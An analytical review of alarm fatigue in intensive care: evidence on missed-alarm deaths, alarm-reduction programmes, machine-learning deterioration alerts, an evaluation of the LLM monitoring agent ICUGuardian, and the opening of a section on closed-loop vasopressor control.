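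Together, the video studies suggest that nurses decide whether to respond to an alarm, and do so fairly well. An alarm system can undermine these decisions by misleading nurses about how urgent a problem is or by leaving them unaware of it.

### A death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after staff did not respond to alarms for his low heart rate. He had left intensive care and was on a surgical floor, four days after an abdominal operation. He had walked in the hall, and his family had visited within an hour of the event. His heart's electrical conduction had failed during the operation, so doctors had scheduled a permanent pacemaker for the following day.

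Bryan, Hopkins and Holden (2012) give the hospital's own account in *Did you hear an alarm?*. As at UCSF, the monitors gave three beeps for a crisis alarm and two for a warning. Somebody had switched off this patient's crisis alarms at the central station, and the volume of his bedside monitor was also off. The hospital never found out who had done this or when. The central monitor gave a two-beep warning for low oxygen. Its later warning for a slow heart rate went on for a long time but sounded exactly the same. No crisis alarm sounded when his heart stopped.

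The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reports that federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the man's death. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs during the 20 minutes in which his heart rate fell and his heart then stopped. Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm deaths for the same newspaper, quotes the state investigators' report, in which nurses said they had become desensitised after hearing alarms all day.

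The main evidence for fatigue here is the nurses' accounts, which they gave after a patient had died. They may not have remembered a sound because they were desensitised to it, but another sound may have masked it, or they may have heard two beeps and taken them for the oxygen warning again. The faults in the equipment's settings are more certain. Bryan and colleagues also found that staff believed the eight-month-old system would always sound for lethal arrhythmias, and had not known that those alarms could be turned off. An on-screen message showed that the arrhythmia alarms were off, but nobody had recognised what it meant.

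The hospital removed the option of switching these alarms off, checked more than 1,100 monitoring devices, set a minimum volume and assigned nurses to watch the central screens. It also changed some default settings to reduce unimportant alarms, and had staff review each day whether a patient still needed monitoring. Its training campaign used the slogan "Every Alarm Warrants Action", although many alarms require none. A Philips executive told Kowalczyk that an industry group had rejected making critical alarms impossible to turn off, because clinicians objected. They sometimes need quiet while they treat the problem that set off the alarm.

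Another patient died that year, this time in intensive care. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the organisation that accredits most US hospitals, describes a 60-year-old man with a head injury whose heart rate rose rapidly while his blood oxygen fell. Alarms sounded for both, but staff did not respond for about an hour, until a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

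### How reliable the death totals are

Writers on alarm fatigue often quote a figure of 566 deaths, which comes from reports that manufacturers and hospitals send to the FDA. The Joint Commission says these deaths were reported between January 2005 and June 2010, or about 100 a year. The FDA's own notice, reproduced in HCPLive's *Growing alarm over alarm fatigue in hospitals*, gives the period as 2005 through 2008, or about 140 a year. Kowalczyk and ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical devices, searched the FDA's database for problems with patient monitor alarms from 2005 to the middle of 2010 and found 216 deaths, or about 40 a year. The searches may have covered different devices, which could explain part of the gap, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

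Even the lower total is not a count of deaths from alarm fatigue. Kowalczyk went through what the manufacturers had concluded in the 216 cases:

- In 49, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the monitor's internal record showed that it had worked. Often the volume was too low for anyone to hear.
- In 25, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose.
- In 40, the alarm had not sounded, usually because staff had not programmed or switched on the monitor correctly.
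- In nearly 100, the manufacturer could not determine what had gone wrong.

Only eight cases involved a malfunction or design flaw, but manufacturers wrote these reports about their own products and so had a reason to blame the staff. At most 74 of the 216 cases clearly involved an alarm that worked but failed to bring help, and not all of those involved alarm fatigue. But excessive noise may also have contributed to deaths that look like the result of setting errors, because nurses sometimes turned the volume down to spare themselves and their patients. Hospital engineers also told the Joint Commission that staff had disconnected monitor speakers or taped over them.

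The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority searched its reports from June 2004 through December 2010 and found 35 deaths related to alarm management. It attributed 31 to human failures and four to equipment. ECRI also counted 35 deaths in the state's data but, according to Kowalczyk, attributed 28 to staff failures, including nine (about a quarter of all 35 deaths) that involved alarm fatigue. An ECRI analyst said many of these patients were old and extremely ill, and might have died even with a prompt response.

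The Joint Commission's database contained 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 were fatal. In its alert, the Joint Commission gives counts for some contributing factors: alarms inappropriately turned off (36 events), absent or inadequate alarm systems (30), inaudible alarms (25) and improper settings (21). It calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in a separate list without numbers, and Bonafide and colleagues, among others, repeat that statement. A footnote in the alert explains that most such events are reported voluntarily by hospitals and that the data should not be used to draw conclusions about frequency or trends.

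*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* quotes the same 98 events and suggests that the real number may be up to ten times higher. Hospitals almost certainly report too few events. But a report that mentions an alarm does not establish that a faster response would have saved the patient, so the total could also overstate the harm from missed alarms. The totals show that patients die after missed alarms, but not how often this happens, whether it is becoming more common, or how many of those deaths fewer false alarms would prevent.

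### Fewer alarms

The most direct remedy is to change when the monitor sounds. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes this change in a paediatric ICU and a children's heart unit in California. The monitors used hierarchical delays, which set the wait before an alarm according to how far a measurement is out of range, and conditional triggers, which sound the alarm only when more than one limit is crossed. A slight fall in oxygen could then correct itself before the alarm sounded, while a severe one would still alert a nurse quickly.

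They counted alarms for four weeks before the change, four weeks after it and four weeks two years later, each time over about 2,000 patient-days. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in the ICU and 82% in the heart unit, and the reduction lasted. Rapid response calls, emergency transfers and code events, in which a team is called to resuscitate a patient, did not increase.

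This is the best result of any programme described here, and it shows whether a live unit can tolerate longer delays, which simulations on stored data do not. But it came from one hospital and had no control group. An earlier poster on the project, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), counted only alarms for extra heartbeats, oxygen saturation and breathing rate. The ICU median for these was only six per patient per day before the change and zero afterwards. An adult unit with far more alarms and different causes might not achieve the same reduction.

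The safety result also calls for caution. According to the poster, the team planned to compare code events in the year before the change with those in the year after. A year is a much better basis than four weeks, but codes are still rare. If a unit had four in one year and six in the next, nobody could tell whether the new settings or chance caused the increase. A finding of "no increase" therefore rules out a disastrous effect, but not a modest harm or a modest benefit.

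Nurses in the project reported fewer unnecessary alarms and said they could respond better to the rest. Yang and colleagues based this on surveys and did not report timing any responses. Families said their sleep had not improved, so alarms may not have been the main thing keeping them awake.

An adult transplant and cardiac ICU had less success. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue in an Intensive Care Unit* describes a pilot project in which the hospital changed default settings, disabled ten types of alarm and trained the staff. Recorded alarms fell by about 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but alarm fatigue did not improve. This conclusion is based on a small survey, which 39 nurses answered before the changes and only 24 of them answered afterwards.

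Nurses could easily fail to notice a 24% reduction in alarms. If 90 of every 100 alarms are nonactionable and the new settings remove 24 of those, 66 of the remaining 76 are still nonactionable, or 87%. A nurse who discounts alarms because they are usually unimportant has almost as much reason to do so as before. The settings would have to remove 75 of the 90, leaving 15 nonactionable alarms for every ten actionable ones, before most nurses would think an alarm worth walking down the corridor to check. These numbers assume that the new settings remove no actionable alarms, which a real programme would have to check. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, encourage hospitals to measure informativeness directly, meaning how much of what the alarms convey is worth knowing. A count of alarms is a poor substitute because, as in this example, it can fall by 24% while the proportion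 that are nonactionable barely changes.

Reducing the number of alarms saves nurses time even if they still discount the rest. In the earlier example of a nurse who hears 187 alarms per shift and spends a minute on each, a 24% reduction would free about 45 minutes. A nurse who already ignores most alarms would save less time.

### Training, reminders and different sounds

Other programmes have tried to change how nurses respond to alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a written guide for ICU nurses. Observers counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They counted it as ineffective if the nurse answered late or silenced the alarm without investigating. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half were still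 counted as ineffective, though a nurse may need only to glance at the patient before silencing a false alarm.

*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* compared two groups of nurses working under the CEASE bundle, a set of alarm-management practices. One group also received a reminder to apply what it had learned. Response times fell by 15% to 23% in that group and did not improve in the other. If lack of time were the only cause of slow responses, a reminder should not have helped, so some of the delay must have come from habit. Whether faster responses are better depends on which alarms the nurses hurried to, because a nurse who goes to more false alarms leaves other patients more often.

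Lewis and Oster had earlier seen 31% fewer alarms after introducing the CEASE bundle, according to the reminder study. Most of these projects measured either response time or the number of alarms, but not both. Fewer alarms could plausibly lead to faster responses, and faster responses to better outcomes, but no study here examined the whole sequence. Yang and colleagues came closest, finding a large reduction in alarms and no visible harm.

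Changing alarm sounds can make alarms easier to recognise, but no less likely to be false. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) compared traditional tones with auditory icons, which are sounds that serve as metaphors for the problem they signal. Volunteers monitored three simulated patients for four minutes each while doing another task, and they responded more accurately to the icons. The international standard now recommends such sounds. At Massachusetts General, a distinct sound for a slow heart rate might have stopped anyone from mistaking it for the oxygen warning. However, four-minute trials with volunteers don't reproduce the conditions staff face ten hours into a night shift.

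Some hospitals have paid people to watch the monitor screens. Kowalczyk reports that Southcoast Health System in Massachusetts hired such staff, at a cost of $1 million in the first year, after a patient died while the battery in his heart monitor was dead. His trace had been flat for more than two hours. A person at a central screen can often tell a loose electrode from a cardiac arrest and call the bedside nurse only for the arrest. Developers now want software to do much the same job.

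### Being watched through the data

Response times don't measure how staff experience alarm work. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep disturbances related to alarms. For *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*, Wang, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 ICU nurses at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, in late 2025 about their working day, patients who had died and the hours after a shift.

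The nurses said they kept part of their attention on the monitor while doing other work. Alarms interrupted them during procedures, and the pump interrupted them again as they wrote their notes afterwards. One said that "your attention gets chopped up". The video studies could not capture this disruption because the cameras timed the nurse's arrival but did not record what the nurse had stopped doing to respond. Several nurses still heard alarms at home, and one remembered the waveform and the sound of a failed resuscitation for a long time.

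Nurses also felt that the monitor exposed them to judgement. One was afraid of being blamed when doctors stood alongside, staring at the screen and urging changes to the vasopressor dose. Another worried that doctors would take unstable numbers as a sign of poor nursing. A senior nurse complained of having great responsibility for the outcome with little power over it, because nurses adjust the drug but do not decide on the treatment.

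Wang and colleagues interviewed fifteen volunteers from one hospital, chosen for variety and not as a representative sample, so this study cannot show how common these feelings are. The interviews do raise the possibility that nurses answer some alarms because others can see the screen, even when they doubt that the patient needs attention. Nurses who discount alarms at some risk to themselves may also not want to admit it to a researcher.

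The nurses asked for clearer levels of urgency, softer sounds, fewer unimportant alarms, and displays that show trends instead of single moments. Two suggested a quiet mode after a resuscitation, which Wang and colleagues treat as an idea to test. The researchers also want developers of AI-supported monitoring to examine whether their tools make staff feel more closely watched. A system that records every alert and how long the nurse took to answer it could make that feeling worse, even if it cut the noise on a unit by three-quarters.

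## AI systems that watch patients and alert staff

A threshold alarm sounds only after a measurement has crossed its limit. Software that reads the patient's whole record can estimate how likely the patient is to get worse in the next few hours and alert staff in advance. Whether this helps depends on how good the estimate is, how often the software sends alerts, who receives them, and whether that person learns anything new from them.

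### From risk score to alert

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues used data from 36,098 ICU admissions in Bern, Switzerland, to build an early model for predicting circulatory failure. They described it in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2020. A patient counted as being in circulatory failure if they had too much lactate in their blood, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen, and either had a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 65 mmHg or lower or were receiving a drug to support the circulation.

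Every five minutes, the software gathered the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, drug doses and age. It also used how often staff had made each measurement, which is informative because staff tend to measure more when they are worried. A large set of decision trees then scored the patient's risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. The researchers also tried deep learning, but the decision trees performed better.

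Somebody then has to choose a threshold for the score. A lower threshold catches more events but sends more alerts. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a patient whose score stayed above it for three hours would set off 36 alerts. Hyland and colleagues therefore silenced the system for 30 minutes after each alert, which would reduce the 36 to six. If the patient went into circulatory failure and recovered during the silence, the system reset so that it could warn of another episode.

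On stored records, the system caught 90% of episodes and gave more than two hours' warning for 81.8%. Hyland and colleagues estimate that a doctor who answered every alert would check each patient once every two eight-hour shifts. In a 20-bed unit, that is about ten alerts per shift, far fewer than the monitors produce.

Some of those alerts would give staff little new information, however. An episode could begin because a doctor started a vasopressor in a patient whose lactate was already high, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor would do. As with arrhythmia alarms, the share of correct alerts also falls when the event is rarer. In Bern, 3.1% of the time points fell in the eight hours before circulatory failure. The figure was 1.8% in MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records that the researchers used as an outside check, and they adjusted the results to the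 Bern rate so the two could be compared. Staff in the US hospital would have seen the unadjusted rate, at which a system that is right half the time in Bern would be right about 36% of the time.

Hospitals also differ widely in how long their systems wait before paging staff again about the same patient. DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, describes a system that recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is above a threshold. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, even if the patient gets much worse in the second hour.

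Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, measured how a long silence between alerts affects detection. They applied simple rules to the records of 50 ICU stays, looking for 175 events such as new kidney injury or a sharp rise in an organ failure score. When the rules sent an alert at every hourly check that met a criterion, they caught 84.6% of the events but sent 45.3 alerts for each event caught. A 12-hour silence reduced this to 5.9 alerts per event caught, but the rules caught only 69.7% of the events. The silence prevented about 6,000 alerts and caused 26 more events to be missed. Few nurses would want those extra alerts, but a fixed timer can't distinguish a repeated alert about the same problem from a sign that the patient is getting worse.

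### After the circulatory failure model

Many similar models followed, most of them designed to predict death or sepsis. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 36 studies of ICU models that keep updating their predictions. Seventeen of the studies covered models that predict death, 12 covered sepsis and only two covered cardiac arrest. Gim and colleagues add that the algorithms that reached clinical use became less accurate there, and that staff tolerated them only after alerts were suppressed or thresholds changed.

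Systems that warn of circulatory failure have also been slow to reach the bedside. In October 2026, seven years after the Bern model, a research group led by the Charité hospital in Berlin was only starting work on a dashboard that warns of circulatory instability, according to *Intensivmedizin* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. Doctors will remain responsible for treatment.

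DeepiCARS, the model that Gim and colleagues tested, is already approved as a medical device in South Korea. VUNO, which makes it, employs two of the five people who wrote the study. Gim and colleagues ran the unchanged model on the records of 30,487 ICU admissions at a hospital that had played no part in its development. They set its threshold so that it gave no more alarms than NEWS2, a common score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. This makes the comparison fair, since almost any system can catch more events by sounding more often. At that alarm rate, DeepiCARS flagged 37 percentage points more of the moments in the 12 hours before an arrest than NEWS2 did.

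The result is less impressive as an early warning. In 53.8% of the admissions with an arrest, the score was already above the threshold when the 12-hour window opened, and it had first crossed the threshold a median of 72 hours before the arrest. Gim and colleagues write that ICU teams generally recognise deterioration but can't tell which patient will arrest in the next several hours. An alert that has been on for three days doesn't help them make that prediction.

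The study also counts deaths without resuscitation as arrests. These made up 2,129 of the 2,782 admissions with an arrest, and the records could not separate out patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. Those deaths are easier to predict and often don't surprise staff. For the 653 arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation, the chance that the model ranked a moment before an arrest above an uneventful moment fell from 96% to 87%, still well above the 72% for NEWS2. The study proposes no alert threshold for use on a ward, so it doesn't show how many alerts a nurse would get.

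### A quiet alarm can look better than it is

A system can have a low alarm rate and a high share of useful alarms while missing most of the events that matter. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026), from the Mass General Brigham hospital group, compared three kinds of alarm in 526 acutely ill patients. Threshold alarms covered heart rate, breathing rate and falls. A score alarm used NEWS, the earlier version of NEWS2. A machine-learning alarm detected unusual combinations of heart rate, breathing rate and activity. The researchers later reviewed the records and counted an alarm as useful if it was associated with a change in the patient's care.

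They give the alarm rates per patient-hour. For 100 patients monitored for one day, those rates come to roughly the following.

| Alarm | Alarms | Useful alarms | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 317 | 23 | 7.3% |
| NEWS | 12 | 3 | 24.7% |
| Machine learning | 77 | 14 | 18.1% |

NEWS has the best percentage and the fewest alarms, but a team relying on it would have received three useful alarms instead of 23. Machine learning removed three-quarters of all alarms and kept more than half of the useful ones, which looks like the better trade-off. Several alarms can concern the same problem, so the table doesn't show how many problems each method would have missed.

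The patients were receiving hospital care at home, where a threshold alarm sounded about three times a day, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers in an ICU. Biofourmis, which sells remote monitoring technology, funded the study. Like the work on DeepiCARS, the study used previously stored data.

### When staff received the alerts

A large recent study by Thomas Nahass and colleagues in *NEJM AI* evaluated alerts in use among general hospital patients in New Jersey. This account comes from RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which ran the alert programme. The programme used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into a widely used electronic health record. The index recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient reached the highest risk category, the system notified the rapid response team, a group with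 critical care training that goes to patients who are getting worse.

Among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it started. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. For every 1,000 high-risk patients, there were about 45 fewer deaths and roughly 120 more stays with a call.

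If the alerts caused the whole fall in deaths, each life saved took fewer than three extra calls. That would be a remarkably large effect, and other causes probably contributed. The odds of dying fell by 24% in the raw data but by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk, so the later patients seem to have been somewhat less ill to begin with. Unrecorded differences between the patients could account for more of the fall. The programme may also have changed who counted as high-risk. If staff began to take vital signs more often, more patients with brief or mild abnormalities would have reached the top category, and the death rate in that category would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

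The alerts were also only one part of the programme. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee first checked how often alerts fired and for whom, corrected the system's oversensitivity, and set the red category at a score of 60 or higher. The committee sent the alerts to the response team instead of the bedside nurse, who already hears the monitors. Andy Anderson, one of the researchers, says in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026) that the hospitals had to standardise their teams so that a full team was available around the clock. RWJBarnabas Health credits the lower mortality to the combination of training, awareness, alerts and notifications. A hospital that bought the software without staffing the team would have little reason to expect the same result.

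An earlier study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), had a stronger design. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients whose scores fall just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcome at the threshold is good evidence that the alert and the response to it caused the difference. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk*, the study covered 9,938 patients on four medical units, and the risk of an escalation in care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alerts. This estimate applies to patients near the threshold and may not hold for those far above it.

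Escalation in that study meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. A rapid response call therefore counted as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey the alerts were supposed to help by prompting more calls. Both choices are defensible, since a call can mean that staff noticed a problem early or that they acted too late. This ambiguity makes a fall in escalations hard to interpret without the death rate.

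Randomised trials give the best protection against differences between patients. One such trial tested the CONCERN system, which detects signs that nurses are worried about a patient. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial protocol, explains that the system's model uses patterns in nursing documentation, which change when a nurse starts to watch a patient more closely. The trial randomised clusters by care setting, so whole teams either had the system or did not. Across 60,893 hospital encounters, patients whose teams had the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay.

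This is strong evidence that an alert system can help, but CONCERN is an unusual one. It appears to work by passing on one staff member's existing worry to others who can act on it. A model that detects danger directly from blood pressure would need its own trial.

There is less evidence for sepsis alerts in emergency departments. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to patients in practice, rather than accuracy alone. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, against about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but this difference alone does not show that more patients survived.

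None of these studies isolates the effect of alerts inside an ICU, where there is reason to expect a smaller effect. A ward nurse may take a patient's blood pressure every few hours, so software that checks the record every 15 minutes can catch a problem hours before anyone would have looked. An intensive care patient has a continuous pressure reading and a nurse nearby. Staff there usually have the measurement already, so an alert has to add an interpretation they have not reached.

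### How ICUGuardian works

Yang, Qiu and colleagues tried to supply that interpretation with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their system, ICUGuardian, checks the patient's record every hour and can alert staff to deterioration, such as a failing kidney, or to a likely need for a vasopressor, a ventilator, continuous dialysis or a blood product. It works at level one on the ladder of autonomy, although an alert that names a treatment comes close to a recommendation.

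Before the first check, a doctor or nurse tells the system in ordinary language what to watch for. Five sub-agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools, then divide the work.

- The Planner reads the instructions and clinical guidelines and writes a monitoring plan, with the criteria for each kind of alert.
- The State-maintenance agent updates the record of the patient's condition every hour, including trends and current treatments.
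- The Monitoring agent compares that record with the plan and proposes alerts, with reasons.
- The Summary agent condenses the patient's course every 12 hours.
- The Question-answering agent replies when a clinician asks about the patient or an alert.

The sub-agents share a memory of five linked files, which hold the plan, the patient's state, past alerts, past questions and the summaries. Alerts have their own file because if the system recorded "possible need for a ventilator" among the patient's findings, a later check might treat that guess as a fact. The software also locks the plan once the Planner has finished it, so that the system can't drift from what the clinician asked for. The disadvantage is that a plan written for a patient with pneumonia stays in force if he starts to bleed on the third day, even if it doesn't cover bleeding.

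A language model proposes each alert, but a fixed rule decides whether staff receive it. The rule works in three steps.

1. If the alert is for a treatment that the patient is already receiving, the software withholds it.
2. If there is no unresolved episode of the same problem in the memory, the software sends the alert.
3. If there is one, the software withholds the alert unless the memory contains new evidence from after the last alert and the patient has got worse.

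In one test case, a MAP of 64 set off an alert for low pressure. The pressure recovered to 67 and then fell to 60. The patient was no longer receiving norepinephrine, and ICUGuardian warned that he might need it again 79 minutes before staff restarted it, according to the record. A 12-hour timer on pressure-related alerts would have blocked that warning.

The rule depends on the accuracy of a record written by a language model. If the State-maintenance agent fails to note that the patient has got worse, the rule will withhold an alert that staff needed.

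The system would be of limited use for the man with septic shock, whose MAP fell from 70 to 58 while he was on norepinephrine. It would not warn that he needed a vasopressor, because he was already on one. It could still alert staff to his low blood pressure, but the effect of norepinephrine changes within minutes, and the alert would come only at the next hourly check, long after his bedside monitor had sounded.

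### The replay results

Yang and colleagues tested ICUGuardian by replay evaluation, feeding it stored patient records in time order and hiding everything that had not yet happened. The records covered 317.5 patient-days from 100 stays in three US databases, with 7,742 hourly checks. The researchers looked for 442 reference events: 61 starts of one of the four treatments, 175 changes in organ function that depend on several measurements, and 206 single measurements crossing a limit.

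The main comparison was with the same language model, Qwen3.5, working as a single agent. It had the same records and general tools, including a way to keep notes, but not the shared memory, the division of labour or the rule against repeats.

| Reference events | ICUGuardian: caught | ICUGuardian: alerts | Qwen3.5 alone: caught | Qwen3.5 alone: alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 treatment starts | 78.7% | 271 | 41.0% | 876 |
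| 175 changes in organ function | 71.4% | 319 | 13.1% | 227 |
| 206 single measurements | 97.6% | 234 | 78.2% | 1,177 |

The design clearly matters, because ICUGuardian caught nearly twice as many treatment starts as the bare model with less than a third of the alerts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a single agent caught 54.1%, so a different model did not make up for the missing memory. Removing the planning, the state maintenance or the alert rule also reduced performance substantially. The size of the advantage is less certain because there were only 61 treatment starts. ICUGuardian caught 48 of them (78.7%), with a simple 95% interval of about 67% to 87%.

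The 97.6% for single measurements is the least meaningful figure in the table. An alert counted as a catch if it came within two hours before or after the event, so ICUGuardian could get credit for reporting a low blood pressure an hour after the monitor had shown it. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of such models, counts a prediction as an early warning only if the treating clinician does not yet know of the event. Many of these catches would not qualify. The simple threshold rule caught 71.8%, but it was at a disadvantage compared with real monitors because it checked only the latest reading once an hour.

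For organ function, the rules described earlier, with a 12-hour silence, caught 69.7% of the events, almost the same as ICUGuardian, but they sent 714 alerts compared with ICUGuardian's 319. The language model therefore more than halved the alerts without finding noticeably more problems. A hospital would have to decide whether this benefit justifies the added complexity of five language-model agents per patient.

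### Treatment as a stand-in for need

Anticipating treatment is the hardest and most valuable task, but it has the weakest reference events. An alert counted as correct if it came after the first evidence that the patient needed the treatment and before staff started it. Physicians confirmed or corrected estimates of when the need first became visible, which came from rules and, in unclear cases, from another language model. But only patients who received the treatment could provide a reference event.

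Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 matched no eligible treatment start. In 128 of those cases, the patient never received the treatment during the recorded stay. Yang and colleagues found a relevant abnormality at the time of 83 of the 128 alerts, such as low blood pressure when the alert was for a vasopressor. The records don't show whether those patients would have benefited from treatment or whether the doctor saw the abnormality and correctly waited. The other 45 alerts, about one in six of all 271, had neither a treatment nor an abnormality to support them.

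These figures are better than they would be on an ordinary ward, because the researchers' sample favoured stays that contained reference events. If a more typical group of patients had half as many treatment starts but set off the same number of unmatched alerts, the share of alerts with an eligible treatment start would fall from 28% to about 16%.

ICUGuardian also had an advantage over the staff whose decisions it was anticipating, because it could see some laboratory results before the laboratory had reported them. Two of the three databases, which supplied 75 of the 100 stays, list results under the time when staff took the sample. But the agent lacked other information that staff had. The researchers removed doctors' and nurses' notes to avoid revealing what came next, and no record includes everything a nurse sees at the bedside.

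Three ICU physicians rated how appropriate a warning would have been at two moments for each of 46 treatments: when ICUGuardian issued an alert and when treatment started. They didn't know which moment was which. They found 82.6% of the alert times acceptable. The alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment and scored 3.70 on a five-point scale, slightly higher than the 3.49 for the treatment start times. Alerts more than 12 hours before treatment scored only 2.73.

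The 82.6% approval rate covers only the ICUGuardian alerts that the researchers could pair with a treatment that took place. Physicians did not review the 128 alerts for treatments that the patient never received, which are the ones most likely to waste a nurse's time. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that, when a patient was going to need treatment, ICUGuardian usually alerted staff at a sensible moment.

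### Answers that sound right

An alert from ICUGuardian comes with reasons, and staff can ask for more. This could save a nurse from searching the record, if the answers are correct. On a benchmark of prepared questions, 7.4% of ICUGuardian's answers contained a serious failure, such as an invented fact, an unsafe recommendation or a major omission. The single-agent systems had rates between 16.8% and 26.3%. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers.

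At that rate, a unit with 20 patients and one question per patient per twelve-hour shift would get about three seriously flawed answers a day. The most common serious flaws were invented facts and unsupported diagnoses, found in 5.7% of answers. These are hard to spot in a fluent paragraph unless the nurse checks the patient's record, and the tool was supposed to save the nurse from reading it.

The benchmark also did not test whether ICUGuardian would express uncertainty or justify the alert when questioned about a wrong one, because a system received a question about an event only after correctly alerting to it. Nurses most need a reliable explanation when an alert is wrong.

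The same three physicians also asked 207 questions of their own while following patients through the replay. They rated 93.7% of the answers usable and flagged safety concerns in 2.4%. These results are more encouraging, but the physicians disagreed widely about quality. One considered 78.9% of the answers ready to use without changes, and another only 18.9%.

### What changes when someone acts

In a replay, nobody acts on the alerts, so even if the software sends one at noon, the patient's pressure still falls at 3 p.m. and the doctor still starts norepinephrine at 5 p.m. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that replay cannot show how an earlier response would have changed the patient's course. An alert 4.84 hours ahead might lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, but it might also lead a doctor to give a vasopressor, which can cause harm, to a patient who would have recovered without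 one.

Acting on alerts also changes how researchers can measure accuracy. Suppose ICUGuardian warns that a patient will soon need a vasopressor. The nurse finds that the patient is short of fluid and tells the doctor, who corrects it, so the patient never needs the drug. The replay's rules would count that alert as wrong, although it worked as intended. A test that takes treatment as proof of need can therefore make a live system look less accurate as its alerts help staff prevent more treatment.

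A comparison group solves much of this problem. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 ward patients in New York in which the software generated alerts for everyone but sent them to staff for only one group. Researchers can then compare patients who reached the same threshold and whose nurses were warned with those whose nurses were not. The study did not randomise its patients, but an ICU could use the same method and choose at random which patients' alerts reach staff.

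Such a trial would also have to count all the alarms at the bed, since ICUGuardian does not switch any of them off. In the replay it sent about 1.6 alerts per patient per day for treatments and single measurements, and roughly two more in the stays where the researchers also tested for changes in organ function. Three or four alerts a day is far fewer than the 187 audible alarms per bed per day that Drew and colleagues counted. But the nurse has to read an argument and form a judgement for each alert, which takes longer than glancing at a monitor, and a low blood pressure would produce an alarm from the monitor and then a message from the agent up to an hour later.

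To reduce the total number of alerts, a hospital would have to remove some of the monitor's alarms and rely on the agent instead. It could not do that for cardiac arrest or a sudden fall in blood pressure, because an hourly check is far too slow. The agent could more plausibly replace alarms for slower changes, such as repeated warnings about mildly low oxygen in a patient known to have poor lung function. Yang and colleagues did not test removing any alarms, so the replay supports adding ICUGuardian to the existing alarms but gives no evidence that it could safely replace any of them.

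## How a controller sets the rate of an infusion pump

ICUGuardian checks a patient's record once an hour and leaves treatment to staff. A closed-loop controller works much faster. Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues (2022), in *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, tested one on 12 patients having abdominal surgery. It changed the norepinephrine rate about 4.8 times a minute, or more than 1,100 times in a typical four-hour session. The arithmetic behind each change can be simple enough to do by hand, but timing is harder because the controller has to choose the next dose before the last one has had its full effect.

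### One cycle

Suppose a level-four controller is treating the man with septic shock when his MAP falls from its target of 70 to 58.

1. The arterial line measures the pressure, and the monitor passes the value to the controller.
2. The controller checks the signal. It discards impossible values and sudden jumps, and smooths the rest.
3. It subtracts the measured MAP from the target. The result, 70 − 58 = 12, is the error.
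4. It calculates a new dose from the error, say 8 micrograms per minute instead of 6, and compares it with the limits that staff have set.
5. It sends the pump the matching rate, 30 millilitres per hour.
6. The drug flows down the tubing and takes effect, and the next measurement starts a new cycle.

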